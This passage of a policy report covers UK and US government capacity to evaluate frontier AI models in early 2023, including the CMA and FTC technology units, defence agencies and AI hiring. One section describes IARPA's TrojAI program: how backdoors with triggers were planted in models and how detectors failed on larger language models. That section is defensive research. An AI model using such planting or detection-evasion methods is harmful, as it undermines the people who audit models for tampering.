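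Jean Innes, who became the institute's chief executive that summer, told the Lords that she did not accept the criticisms. She mentioned its work with MI5, the domestic security service, and a project with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic service to make air traffic control more resilient. The institute had also helped the data protection regulator write guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. This was useful applied research, but it does not answer the charge that the institute had fallen behind on large language models. Innes came close to conceding that point when she said most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, and that their budgets for staff and chips required a "step change" from everybody else.

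EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), which an outside panel began in 2023, found that the institute's governance was one of the barriers to its acting as a truly national body, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'*. But the panel judged some of the institute's research to be internationally leading and recommended another five years of funding, as Innes noted in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

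The AI Council had a better answer than the Turing Institute to the charge of having missed language models. In December 2022, three months before the government announced the taskforce, the council sent it a memo urging rapid action to build national capability in foundation models, according to the council's follow-up briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), which came from a group that Lawrence led. However, ChatGPT had come out on 30 November, so the memo does not prove that the council anticipated the technology. Lawrence told the Lords in September 2023, when the council no longer existed, that he had first tried to give advice in this area "way back" in September, presumably of 2022. He had wanted Britain to work with Canada and its other intelligence allies. If he meant advice about language models, at least one council member was paying attention to them before ChatGPT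 came out, but his remark is too vague to be sure.

Lawrence supported the taskforce but thought it was getting too much attention for its size. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, spent about £7 billion a year. It had put £30 million into a research hub for trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton, and another £30 million into one for responsible AI. Like the National Science Foundation's grants in the US, these hubs paid for expertise in universities but gave the government no team of its own. Lawrence also warned that a central team of specialists can learn a new technology quickly but struggles to pass on what it learns to the rest of an organisation. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to improve hospitals and call centres, but it matters less for testing frontier models, which a few specialists can do in one place.

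## What could the technology units of the FTC and the CMA do?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) each employed technologists to work out what companies' software was doing. Both agencies enforce competition and consumer law, so their technologists studied search engines, online reviews and leaks of customer data. The CMA's unit was larger and could probably have run a simple benchmark on a chatbot. But when the CMA reviewed the market for foundation models in May 2023, it relied on tests run by others.

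### How many technologists each agency had

The FTC opened its Office of Technology on 17 February 2023. Its announcement gave no staff numbers, but officials told the Washington Post that the office would add roughly a dozen technologists to the 10 the agency already had, according to Slashdot's *FTC Launches New Office to Investigate Tech Companies, Seeks Tech Researchers*. Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office to help it keep up* put the target at around 22. The FTC was still recruiting when the office opened, so 10 is the better figure for most of early 2023. The whole agency had around 1,200 employees that April, according to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023).

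The CMA had started building a comparable team earlier. It opened its Data, Technology and Analytics unit in February 2019 and had recruited 15 data scientists by May. Stefan Hunt, who founded the unit, wrote in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022) that it had grown to almost 50 people. The whole agency employed about 928, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2022 to 2023* (2023).

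| | FTC | CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | About 10 in February 2023, with about 22 planned | Almost 50 in June 2022 |
| All staff | Around 1,200 in April 2023 | About 928 in 2022–23 |
| Specialists as a share of staff | Just under 1 per cent | About 5 per cent |

The comparison probably overstates the CMA's lead. The CMA's total included behavioural scientists and people who recover evidence from phones and computers, whom the FTC may not have counted as technologists. The FTC also had technical experts in three older divisions, and it is unclear whether its count of 10 included them. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* credits those divisions with much of the agency's earlier work. The CMA still seems to have had a real lead in data science and engineering.

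### What the technologists did

In Hunt's view, the CMA's technologists were most useful as advisers. One or two would join the lawyers and economists on a case and help write the questions that the CMA sent to a company. They read the answers, along with internal documents and the specifications of the company's systems. They also went to meetings with the company, where they sometimes realised that its technical explanations were misleading. In an investigation of how Meta used advertising data, the unit brought in a data scientist who had worked with machine learning for years, and he identified lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed.

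Some of the unit's work was auditing algorithms, which means checking whether an automated system treats customers or competitors as it should. Before the CMA investigated how Google and Amazon dealt with fake reviews, the unit collected reviews from several websites and used its own methods to look for suspicious patterns. This helped the CMA decide whom to investigate and gave the unit experience it could use to judge the companies' detection methods. Of the unit's work, this was perhaps the closest to an independent model evaluation, because the CMA made its own measurements.

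Six of the staff were behavioural specialists, who studied how the design of a website or app steers people's choices. They catalogued 21 design practices that could harm consumers or competition. In cases about antivirus software and video games, they examined the emails, web pages and notifications that companies showed to customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically. The specialists looked at whether customers could understand the terms and how easily they could cancel.

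The FTC had similar plans for its new office. Its technologists would check whether an "AI-powered" product did what the seller claimed, or whether software for evaluating teachers had unfair effects on their pay and tenure. They would also help with the agency's research and policy work. Nguyen, who led the office, said it would work on cases across the economy, according to Nextgov's *FTC Launches New Office of Technology for 'In-House Skills'* (2023). The FTC had often brought in outside experts case by case, which it now considered insufficient.

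### Google's searches and Drizly's passwords

A CMA study of digital advertising, which began in July 2019, illustrates what the British unit could do with a company's data. The CMA wanted to know how much of an advantage Google gained over Microsoft's Bing by handling more searches. A search engine can learn from what people click on, but only if enough people have searched for the same thing.

The CMA obtained a week of UK searches from both companies. Searches can contain home addresses and other private details, so the CMA received the text in hashed form. A hash function turns a phrase into a string of characters that is hard to convert back, but the same phrase always gives the same string. The unit could therefore see when Google and Bing had received the same search, but could not read it.

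The unit then sorted each company's searches from the most common to the rarest. Bing's data included fewer than 1 per cent of the phrases in the rarest 30 per cent of Google's searches, while Google's data included more than 30 per cent of the phrases in the rarest 30 per cent of Bing's. By this measure, Google's data on unusual searches was over 30 times better. The result encouraged the team to consider making Google share some of its search data with competitors.

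For another part of the study, the CMA's unit used an experiment that Google had designed and run on cookies, the small files that help advertisers follow people between websites. The unit analysed millions of rows of results and estimated that websites earned about 70 per cent less from advertising when cookies were blocked. A government could likewise analyse the data from a developer's tests of a language model. It might find mistakes, or a summary that made the model look safer than the results showed, but it would learn nothing about abilities the developer had not tested.

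The clearest example from the FTC involves less data. In October 2022 the agency took action against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, over security failures that had exposed the personal data of 2.5 million people. The FTC cites this as a case where its technologists helped to design remedies. The FTC required Drizly to use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. Many companies ask employees for a password and then a code sent by text message, but an attacker with a convincing fake website can trick someone into typing both. A physical security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site. The FTC also made Drizly publish and follow a schedule for how long it would keep customers' data.

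The FTC's technologists knew enough to specify a measure that would work at Drizly. A lawyer without their help might have told the company to take "reasonable" precautions and left it to decide what that meant. The technologists' knowledge would also have helped the agency check whether an AI developer was protecting its model's weights from theft, though that is a separate question from what the model could do.

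### Which skills would carry over to a language model

A basic benchmark needs a program that sends thousands of questions to an API, saves the replies and marks them. The CMA's unit could almost certainly have written one. Its data scientists and engineers worked mainly in Python, the usual language for such programs, and kept old versions of their code and data so they could repeat an analysis. They had built a cloud platform for sensitive data, which held over 160 terabytes by mid-2022. During the pandemic, when more than 15,000 consumer complaints arrived in the busiest week, they had also used machine learning to sort complaints by company and type of business. With some adaptation, similar tools could have sorted a chatbot's replies.

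The behavioural specialists had a less obvious advantage, which was some experience of running experiments on people. In mid-2022 they were finishing their first, on how misleading environmental claims affect what people choose to buy. An uplift study of a chatbot is also an experiment on people, and few machine learning engineers have much practice at running those.

Testing for dangerous capabilities would have been much harder for either agency. Sorting complaints does little to prepare staff to draw out a model's hidden skills or judge whether its advice would help an attacker. The software that sorts complaints is far smaller than GPT-4, and a person can check its answers by reading the complaint. The CMA's cloud platform is also weak evidence that the unit could have run a large model itself, because storing and analysing data does not necessarily require the expensive chips that such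 a model needs.

The two agencies were also used to investigating things that had already happened. Drizly had lost its customers' data and Google had received the searches, so investigators could look for answers in the companies' records. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help with a cyberattack has to create the evidence by running a test, because it cannot wait for somebody to succeed. The unit's work on fake reviews is a partial exception, since it gathered its own data, but the reviews were already online.

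The FTC planned to hire specialists in AI and machine learning for its new office, but it is unclear how many had joined by June 2023. The agency's first priority for them was investigations, and in July news outlets reported that it was investigating OpenAI.

### The CMA's review of foundation models

The CMA made foundation models a priority in its 2022 scan of important future technologies, according to a CMA press release (2023). Its technology unit and digital markets team ran these scans together. On 4 May 2023, the CMA opened an "initial review" of foundation models.

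The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) set out the review's three themes at the launch. The first was whether new companies could compete to build the models, given how much data, computing power, money and expertise they would need. The second was whether a few companies could use their control of the models to gain an unfair advantage in other markets, such as search engines and office software. The third was consumer protection, above all the risk that chatbots would give people false or misleading information. The CMA left out artificial general intelligence and most questions about whether AI systems would behave as people intended, because it thought other parts of government were better placed to deal with them.

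The CMA planned to gather evidence from existing research, meetings and short requests for information. It would send the requests to developers, academics, investors and suppliers of data and computing power, among others. Anyone else could write in by 2 June. None of these methods involved testing a model.

The CMA did not announce a formal market study or mention any duty to answer the requests in its launch document, so the review seems to have depended largely on cooperation. According to a law firm's note on LexBlog, the agency would decide afterwards whether to look further at any issue, for example under its markets, competition or consumer law powers. Companies still had a reason to choose their words carefully, because the CMA warned them that it might use what they said in its own enforcement work or pass it to another authority.

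The CMA heard from more than 70 organisations and individuals, and published its findings on 18 September in *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The report includes a table comparing GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 2 and several other models on four benchmarks. The CMA took the scores from developers and other published sources, so some of the comparisons are unfair. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT-4 scored 95.3 and PaLM 2 scored 86.8, but OpenAI had shown its model ten worked examples beforehand and Google had shown its model one. The table marks these differences and has several gaps, which the CMA said illustrated how hard it was to compare models rigorously.

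The CMA also found conflicting evidence about whether GPT-4 was more truthful than GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 gave more factual answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found that GPT-4 produced more false stories when testers tried to elicit them. Both could be right, because a model can become better at answering questions and also more likely to write convincing falsehoods on request. The CMA reported both results and concluded that GPT-4 was more factual on average. The CMA could probably have repeated NewsGuard's test with an ordinary subscription, a list of false claims and a few days' work.

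The press also reported that early versions of Microsoft's Bing Chat had tried to manipulate users. The CMA said it had not verified these reports. It would have had trouble doing so by May, because Microsoft had limited the length of conversations after the reports appeared, so an investigator would have been testing a changed product.

The CMA's technology unit may not have had much time for experiments. In April 2023 the CMA described its technology insight team, the part of the unit that advised on investigations, as relatively small. The team was advertising six posts and had recently worked on Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision and an investigation of mobile browsers. Also, the review's purpose was to understand a market, and an agency can learn a lot about who controls chips and data without testing a chatbot.

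The CMA saw that the lack of independent testing was a problem. It observed that developers usually evaluated their own models and that academics and auditors might not get enough access to check the results. If so, customers would struggle to compare products, and developers would have less reason to compete on accuracy. It noted that some private firms had begun to sell testing services, and that regulators could buy them.

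## Did defence, intelligence and nuclear agencies have more than the public record shows?

Defence, intelligence and nuclear agencies almost certainly had more machine learning expertise in early 2023 than they disclosed. It is much less likely that any of them had an established program for testing frontier models. Their published research was mostly on other kinds of AI, and most of the organised work on language models that they have since acknowledged began in August 2023 or later. But they did have secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that the developers lacked.

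### DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to do ambitious military research. DARPA's *GARD* describes a program on tiny changes to an input that can make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, altering a photograph of a tank could make software identify it as a car. The program's testbed, Armory, let researchers test their defences against known attacks and then vary the conditions, according to DARPA (2021). Armory had much the same purpose as NIST's Dioptra, and the same limits.

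DARPA's staff were following language models. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2023 Matt Turek, a DARPA official, classed ChatGPT as "second wave" AI. His team was particularly interested in a third wave, which would combine statistical learning with explicit rules and handle context better. Asked about frontier models later that year, DARPA replied, "We intend to be able to do work on frontier models." For a competition on AI and cybersecurity, it relied on Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to give the contestants access to computing. Three years later, DARPA was still looking to the companies for expertise and capabilities, which a presentation by Marge (2026) proposed combining with new talent from universities.

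### TrojAI and the search for planted behaviour

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI program, which started in 2020, looked for trojans, which are behaviours that somebody has secretly planted in a model. A trojan appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger, so an agency that buys a model could test it thoroughly and still miss the trojan.

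*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program worked. In the early rounds, testers added a small coloured shape to some pictures of traffic signs and gave those pictures the wrong label. A model trained on the pictures learned to read ordinary signs correctly but to misread signs with the shape. The testers trained thousands of models, about half with trojans. Researchers at universities and companies wrote software to detect the trojans, and NIST ran it on models the researchers had never seen.

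Some of this software looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which was quick but worked best on small models. Other software searched for an input that would trigger a planted behaviour. This took much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

By the end, the program had produced 19,264 models, of which only 194, or 1 per cent, were large language models.

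| Type of model | First round | Models | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 6,790 | 150 MB |
| Language models for single tasks | March 2021 | 6,882 | 160 MB |
| Finding objects in images | Summer 2022 | 918 | 230 MB |
| Cybersecurity | December 2022 | 2,568 | 17 MB |
| Agents in simulated worlds | July 2023 | 1,912 | 32 MB |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 194 | 4,200 MB |

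The single-task language models did jobs such as classifying text as positive or negative. The program could start on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and its first round on them came 14 months later. The largest model in the program had 9 billion parameters, compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas that still need work.

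The trojans in the first large language models tested were too easy to detect. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and models that had learned this trigger often completed the phrase after seeing only its first word. The four best detectors perfectly separated the models with trojans from the clean ones. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case they did about as well as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

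TrojAI would have been only modest preparation for testing GPT-4. The detectors needed a model's weights, which OpenAI did not share. They were also designed to detect tampering, but a model can help an attacker even if nobody has tampered with it. NIST had an answer key for TrojAI, as it did for its face recognition tests, but nobody had one for GPT-4's capabilities.

The program's staff would have been more useful than its software for testing a frontier model. They had trained thousands of neural networks, kept test material secret and run other people's code safely on government machines. Planting a trojan in a finished language model also takes fine-tuning, a skill an evaluator would need to remove a model's refusals. The final report lists 11 testers from NIST and seven from Sandia, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, and others from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie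 Mellon universities. Some may have joined after early 2023, but the list is good evidence that the government and its laboratories had people who could have learned to test a frontier model fairly quickly.

### The Pentagon and the National Security Agency

The Defense Department created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in June 2022 to spread the use of AI across the department, according to *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023), a note by the law firm Wiley. On 10 August 2023 the department set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO to examine generative AI, C4ISRNET (2023) reported. The CDAO said the task force would develop, evaluate and monitor the department's uses of the technology. That would involve some testing, but mainly of whether a model was safe and useful for the armed forces, rather than whether it could help a terrorist.

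In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, according to MeriTalk. Any outside estimate of how many of its staff could have tested a language model would therefore be little more than a guess.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, is more likely to have had expertise that the public record doesn't show. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) includes a short summary of a joint evaluation of the agency's AI. The inspectors found that NSA had taken steps to build AI into its signals intelligence work but needed a better inventory of its AI capabilities and clearer rules for documenting them. This suggests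 that NSA had some AI tools it wasn't keeping track of.

The full evaluation is classified, although the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) directs readers to a copy, presumably with redactions, in the department's freedom of information library. Even the full version would not settle the question, because the inspectors finished in October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT came out, and were studying how NSA used AI in its own work. Building software to sort or translate intercepted messages, like the CMA's work on sorting complaints, would have done little to prepare staff to test what a hacker could do with a chatbot.

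The NSA was still deciding what to do about generative AI in the summer of 2023. That September its director, General Paul Nakasone, said the agency had recently completed a "roadmap" that covered how it might use the technology, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023). Later that month he announced an AI Security Center, which would work on evaluation methods, among other things. Joint Base San Antonio reported that the centre would bring together the NSA's existing work on AI and security, so some of that work must have started earlier, but it is unclear whether any of it involved large language models.

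### What Britain's cyber security centre published

GCHQ is the British counterpart of the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public and businesses as well as the government. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the NCSC published *ChatGPT and large language models*, a blog post by two of its technical directors, named only as David C and Paul J. They expected more convincing phishing emails, particularly from skilled attackers who wrote poorly in their victims' language. They also thought attackers might use chatbots to try unfamiliar techniques once inside a network.

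They were less worried about malicious software. A language model could save an expert time on simple tasks, because the expert could check its work, but on complex tasks the expert would be quicker writing the software than correcting the model's mistakes. They saw only a "low risk" that a less skilled attacker would produce highly capable malware, because a novice could not reliably spot those mistakes. They expected this to change as models improved.

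The post's assessment was sensible and showed a clear understanding of how language models worked. But the post described no original tests, gave no success rates, and did not compare novices who had a chatbot with novices who did not. It discussed ChatGPT but did not mention GPT-4. It is therefore good evidence that GCHQ had people who could think clearly about the risks, but weak evidence that the agency was measuring those risks.

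In a speech later in 2023, the NCSC's chief executive said the centre had been focused on AI "for years" (Cameron, 2023). According to Infosecurity Magazine, an NCSC post after the speech conceded that the world's technology community did not yet fully understand what language models could do or how they might fail. Both statements are believable, because an organisation can spend years on machine learning and still find a new kind of model hard to assess.

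The Ministry of Defence had its own research organisation, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and a newer Defence AI Centre to encourage the use of AI in the armed forces. The laboratory probably employed machine learning specialists. It is even less clear than in GCHQ's case what either body could have done with a frontier model in early 2023.

### Why secret knowledge mattered

If a chatbot gave a detailed answer about how to build part of a nuclear weapon, a physicist without a security clearance could spot basic errors but could not compare the details with a real design. A government weapons scientist could make that comparison, but could not simply tell the developer which details were right, because that might also help somebody build the weapon. Anthropic later said that a company would struggle to evaluate nuclear risks alone because this information is sensitive.

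The government's advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, because many private specialists could also tell whether an attack worked by trying it on a practice system. The agencies would have known more about foreign hackers' current methods and about weaknesses that were not yet public, which could have helped them choose realistic tests.

Secrecy also made the tests harder to run. David C and Paul J warned that the company behind a public chatbot can see what its users ask, and that a question may be sensitive because of who asks it and when. A weapons scientist who asked ChatGPT about a component might have revealed to OpenAI that it mattered. To ask such questions safely, an agency needed a copy of the model on its own secure machines, or a developer willing to install one there.

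The first known arrangement of this kind for nuclear risks began in April 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the results.

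After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a low enough classification level to share. Anthropic used the list to build software that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The company said the hardest part was working around the limits on what each side could tell the other, rather than the technology. In early 2023, even an agency with excellent weapons scientists would have had to solve that problem before it could help a developer.

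### Could there have been a secret testing program?

The later dates count against a secret program, but some count less than others. Task Force Lima is fairly weak evidence, because the Pentagon could have set up a public task force on using generative AI while a classified team studied its dangers. Anthropic's belief that it was first is not conclusive either, because the company might not have known if an agency had been running another developer's model or the leaked copy of LLaMA.

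The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) is better evidence. In it, President Biden gave the NSA 120 days to "develop the capability" for rapid, systematic and classified testing of how much models could help with cyberattacks. He told the Energy Department to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to create automated tests, a way for experts to question models, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly. Biden would have had little reason to order all this in October 2024 if the agencies already had it in early 2023.

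But an agency ordered to develop a capability may already have some of it. The NNSA had been testing Claude for six months when the memorandum gave it such an order. The NSA may likewise have done some testing that it never announced. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which is described in the published text only as covering further sensitive issues, including hostile countries' use of AI.

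The most plausible hidden work in early 2023 was small. A few specialists at NSA, GCHQ or a weapons laboratory could have put LLaMA on a secure computer in March and asked it questions that they could not send to OpenAI. They had the motive and probably the skills, and the American laboratories had plenty of computing power. No public evidence shows that anyone did this, but it would be a little surprising if nobody had. However, LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, and the agencies could not have obtained a version of GPT-4 without refusals unless OpenAI had cooperated.

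A secret test would also have been of limited use to civilian officials who never heard about it. Biden's 2024 memorandum required every agency that tested AI systems for safety to send the results to the US AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. That institute did not exist in early 2023. In Britain, the Foundation Model Taskforce had no permanent chair to receive such results until June 2023. The director of GCHQ had joined its advisory board by September.

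## Why did so few machine learning specialists work in government?

Companies paid machine learning specialists far more than governments did, but pay was only part of the reason so few worked in government. Universities also paid less than companies, yet in 2021 about 40 times as many new AI PhDs in North America went into academia as into government. Most government jobs offered neither a company's salary nor a university's opportunities for research. The US government had not published an estimate of how many AI specialists it employed or needed.

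### Where new AI PhDs took jobs

The best North American figures cover new PhD graduates. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on a survey of computing departments. Of the new AI PhDs in 2021, 65.4 per cent went into industry, 28.2 per cent into academia and 0.7 per cent into government. The others were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

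Those percentages describe very few people. Subtracting the index's counts for industry and academia from its total, which also includes government, gives the number who became government employees.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 |

Government had never employed many of these graduates, and its share fell as companies hired more. It hired six to eight a year from 2010 to 2014, when there were fewer graduates overall. From 2010 to 2021, fewer than 60 went into government and about 1,400 into industry.

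The survey covers only the first jobs of new PhDs, so it misses anyone who joined a government later or had no doctorate. It also includes Canada. A PhD in AI might be about robots or medical images, so even the two graduates of 2021 may have known little about language models.

Counts of the existing federal workforce were much less specific. The government's main job category for information technology covered nearly 100,000 employees, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Transitioning to Skills-Based Hiring for IT, AI*. Many of them worked in cybersecurity, and the total does not show how many had trained a neural network.

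### What the British figures counted

The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) put digital professionals at 4 per cent of the British civil service, compared with an industry average of 8 to 12 per cent. The civil service employed over half a million people, so 4 per cent was at least 20,000. *Staffing cuts add to digital skills shortages* (Horton, 2023) cited a parliamentary committee's figure of about 4.5 per cent. The government estimated that it needed more than twice as many digital professionals.

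UK departments were struggling to fill existing jobs. Unfilled digital, data and technology posts rose from about 3,900 in April 2022 to 4,100 that October, and 37 per cent of recruitment campaigns failed, according to the National Audit Office.

These figures are weak evidence about machine learning researchers, because the digital workforce included everyone from web developers to people maintaining very old systems, such as a criminal records database from 1974 that the police still used. The government could have filled all 4,100 vacancies without hiring anyone who had fine-tuned a language model. Still, a government that could not fill ordinary technical jobs was likely to have even more trouble attracting people whom OpenAI and DeepMind also wanted.

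### Missing job categories

Congress had tried to find out how many AI specialists the US government had. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, to estimate the number of AI employees in each agency and forecast how many each would need in two and five years. OPM also had to create or update an "occupational series" for AI, a standard job category that agencies use to describe posts, set qualifications and count staff.

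*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) found that OPM missed its deadlines. OPM was due to give Congress a plan for the series by May 2021, and the series and the estimate by July 2022. In autumn 2022, the researchers found no public sign of any of them.

The researchers studied whether the government had carried out its own AI policies. They identified 45 requirements in the 2020 law and two executive orders signed by President Trump, counting each instruction that an agency "shall" do something. In October and November 2022, they searched agency websites and other public sources for evidence that the agencies had carried out each one. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

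They reported that they could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements as implemented. Their tables give a lower figure of 12 of 45, or 27 per cent. Agencies had failed to implement seven, and the status of the other 26 was unclear.

The team also checked two of the requirements agency by agency. One order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, and 36 of the 41 agencies it probably covered had not done so. The Department of Energy published a plan but wrote "None" in every section. The other order required agencies to list their own uses of AI. Nearly half of the agencies already known to use machine learning had published no list.

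Lawrence and colleagues concluded that agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leadership. This is plausible, but missing paperwork is only indirect evidence that agencies lacked experts. The orders did not make clear which agencies they covered, and some work may have gone unpublished. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022) made the findings public that December, and at least eight agencies then published a list or an explanation, so some had probably neglected the task rather than lacked the people to do it. The lists were also a poor guide to expertise. The order exempted research, and NIST, which had about 22 AI positions, reported no uses of AI.

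OPM's failure to count AI staff is more relevant, because a government that doesn't know how many specialists it has will struggle to plan for more. OPM did not publish a list of AI skills until 6 July 2023, shortly after the period this report covers. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that OPM had provided no documentation of its estimate or forecasts. OPM said it had completed both, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). Ho told the publication that the White House's planned AI "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without a forecast and a job series.

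The lack of a separate job category for AI may not have stopped agencies from hiring anyone. OPM eventually decided against creating one because people in many occupations do AI work. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) instead let agencies add "artificial intelligence" to existing job titles. An agency that wanted a machine learning engineer in early 2023 could already have advertised for a computer scientist. Without a standard description, the advertisement would have been harder to write and the applicants harder to assess, but this was a smaller obstacle than pay.

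### Pay

A researcher who had trained large models would have taken a large pay cut to join a US government agency. In 2023 the main federal pay scale had a maximum of $183,500 a year, with exceptions for a few senior posts. Early that year Anthropic advertised a job writing and testing prompts, the instructions that people give a model, at up to $335,000. Companies could also offer shares.

In October 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce acknowledged that it, too, could not compete on pay, which had "ballooned" for machine learning researchers. The National Audit Office had found that public sector pay was too low even for the general digital staff the government needed.

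Universities faced similar competition. According to Stanford HAI, the median assistant professor of computer science in the US earned about $114,000 for a nine-month year in 2021, and the median full professor about $176,000. Academics can often add to this with summer research grants or consulting. Even so, someone senior enough to be paid near the federal salary ceiling could have earned fairly close to what a university paid.

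Universities lost candidates too. Rejected offers were the most common reason computing departments failed to fill posts in 2021. But 84 new AI PhDs chose academia that year, so salary was not their only concern. Universities let researchers choose their own problems and publish the results, and few government jobs offered as much freedom.

### Slow hiring and security clearance

Governments also had to hire quickly, before candidates accepted other offers. US federal agencies normally have to advertise a job, then rate and rank the applicants under set rules. With "direct hire" authority, an agency can skip much of this and appoint any qualified person. The Office of Personnel Management did not give all agencies this authority for data scientists until September 2023. That December, its *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*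 extended the authority to a range of AI roles.

By April 2024 US federal agencies had hired at least 150 AI experts and expected to have over 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to IT Brew's *Feds issue guidance to federal workers on using AI, hiring AI experts* (2024). The number who could have tested a frontier model was probably much smaller. Under the Office of Personnel Management's 2024 guidance, a job could count as AI work if AI took up a quarter of the employee's time, and many agencies were also recruiting people to manage the agencies' own use of AI.

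In Britain, the National Audit Office thought recruitment was too fragmented across government. The taskforce's staff also had to follow the civil service's "business appointment rules", which can delay or restrict the jobs officials take after leaving. This may have put off researchers who expected to return to a company.

Security clearance requirements ruled out many candidates for secret work. The US normally grants clearances only to citizens, but international students earned 68.6 per cent of the computer science PhDs awarded by North American universities in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. If the proportion was the same in AI, fewer than 100 of the roughly 300 graduates in that year's jobs survey could have got a clearance without first becoming US citizens. Government hired about two graduates, only 2 per cent of those eligible even if both were citizens, so citizenship cannot explain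 most of the shortage.

Clearance was also unnecessary for much of the work, such as running a public benchmark or comparing novices with and without a chatbot.

### The work itself

Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that the hardest part of building the taskforce had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. He blamed pay first, and then the prestige of the leading AI organisations and the chance to learn there. He thought the taskforce could "compete on mission" instead, because it was building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

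Before the Frontier AI Taskforce, a researcher who joined a British department would have had few colleagues to learn from and probably no special access to new models. The taskforce described a "compute divide" between researchers in companies and those in universities and the public sector. Without enough chips, for example, a researcher could not run large experiments on how a model works internally.

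Working without cutting-edge AI systems would have been frustrating and would have harmed a researcher's career. The taskforce advertised for a senior research engineer with excellent knowledge of training, fine-tuning or evaluating "current cutting-edge" systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. People mostly learn these skills by working with such systems. Someone who spent two years in a department without them might have found it hard to get back into a leading laboratory.

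Hogarth's taskforce set out to give its researchers the resources they would have had at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It had the prime minister's backing and a promise of access to the companies' models. It recruited quickly, and its hires included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By early September, after 11 weeks, its researchers had more than 50 years of experience in frontier AI between them, up from three years in June. By the end of October they had 150 years. The AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work, had more than 30 technical researchers after about a year.

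This is the best evidence that low pay did not make recruitment impossible, but it has weaknesses. Adding up years of experience makes a team look stronger, since one professor can add as many years as several younger researchers. The taskforce may also have paid more than the civil service usually did, even if it couldn't match the companies. Hogarth was recruiting after GPT-4 had made many researchers more worried about AI, so the same offer might have attracted fewer people in 2021. He also used his progress reports to advertise jobs, which gave him a reason to stress the mission.

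Pay probably mattered most for the few people who already had senior jobs at frontier developers. It explains less well why government attracted almost nobody else. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the public sector suffered from a "lack of will". Hogarth quoted this in order to reject it, but it was partly fair as a description of the years before the taskforce, because neither government had created many jobs in which a specialist could work on frontier models.

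### Training and borrowing specialists

A government could have avoided some of this competition by training its own staff. The CMA's data scientists, for instance, would have needed little training to run a basic benchmark. Learning to draw out a model's hidden abilities would have taken them longer and required guidance from someone experienced.

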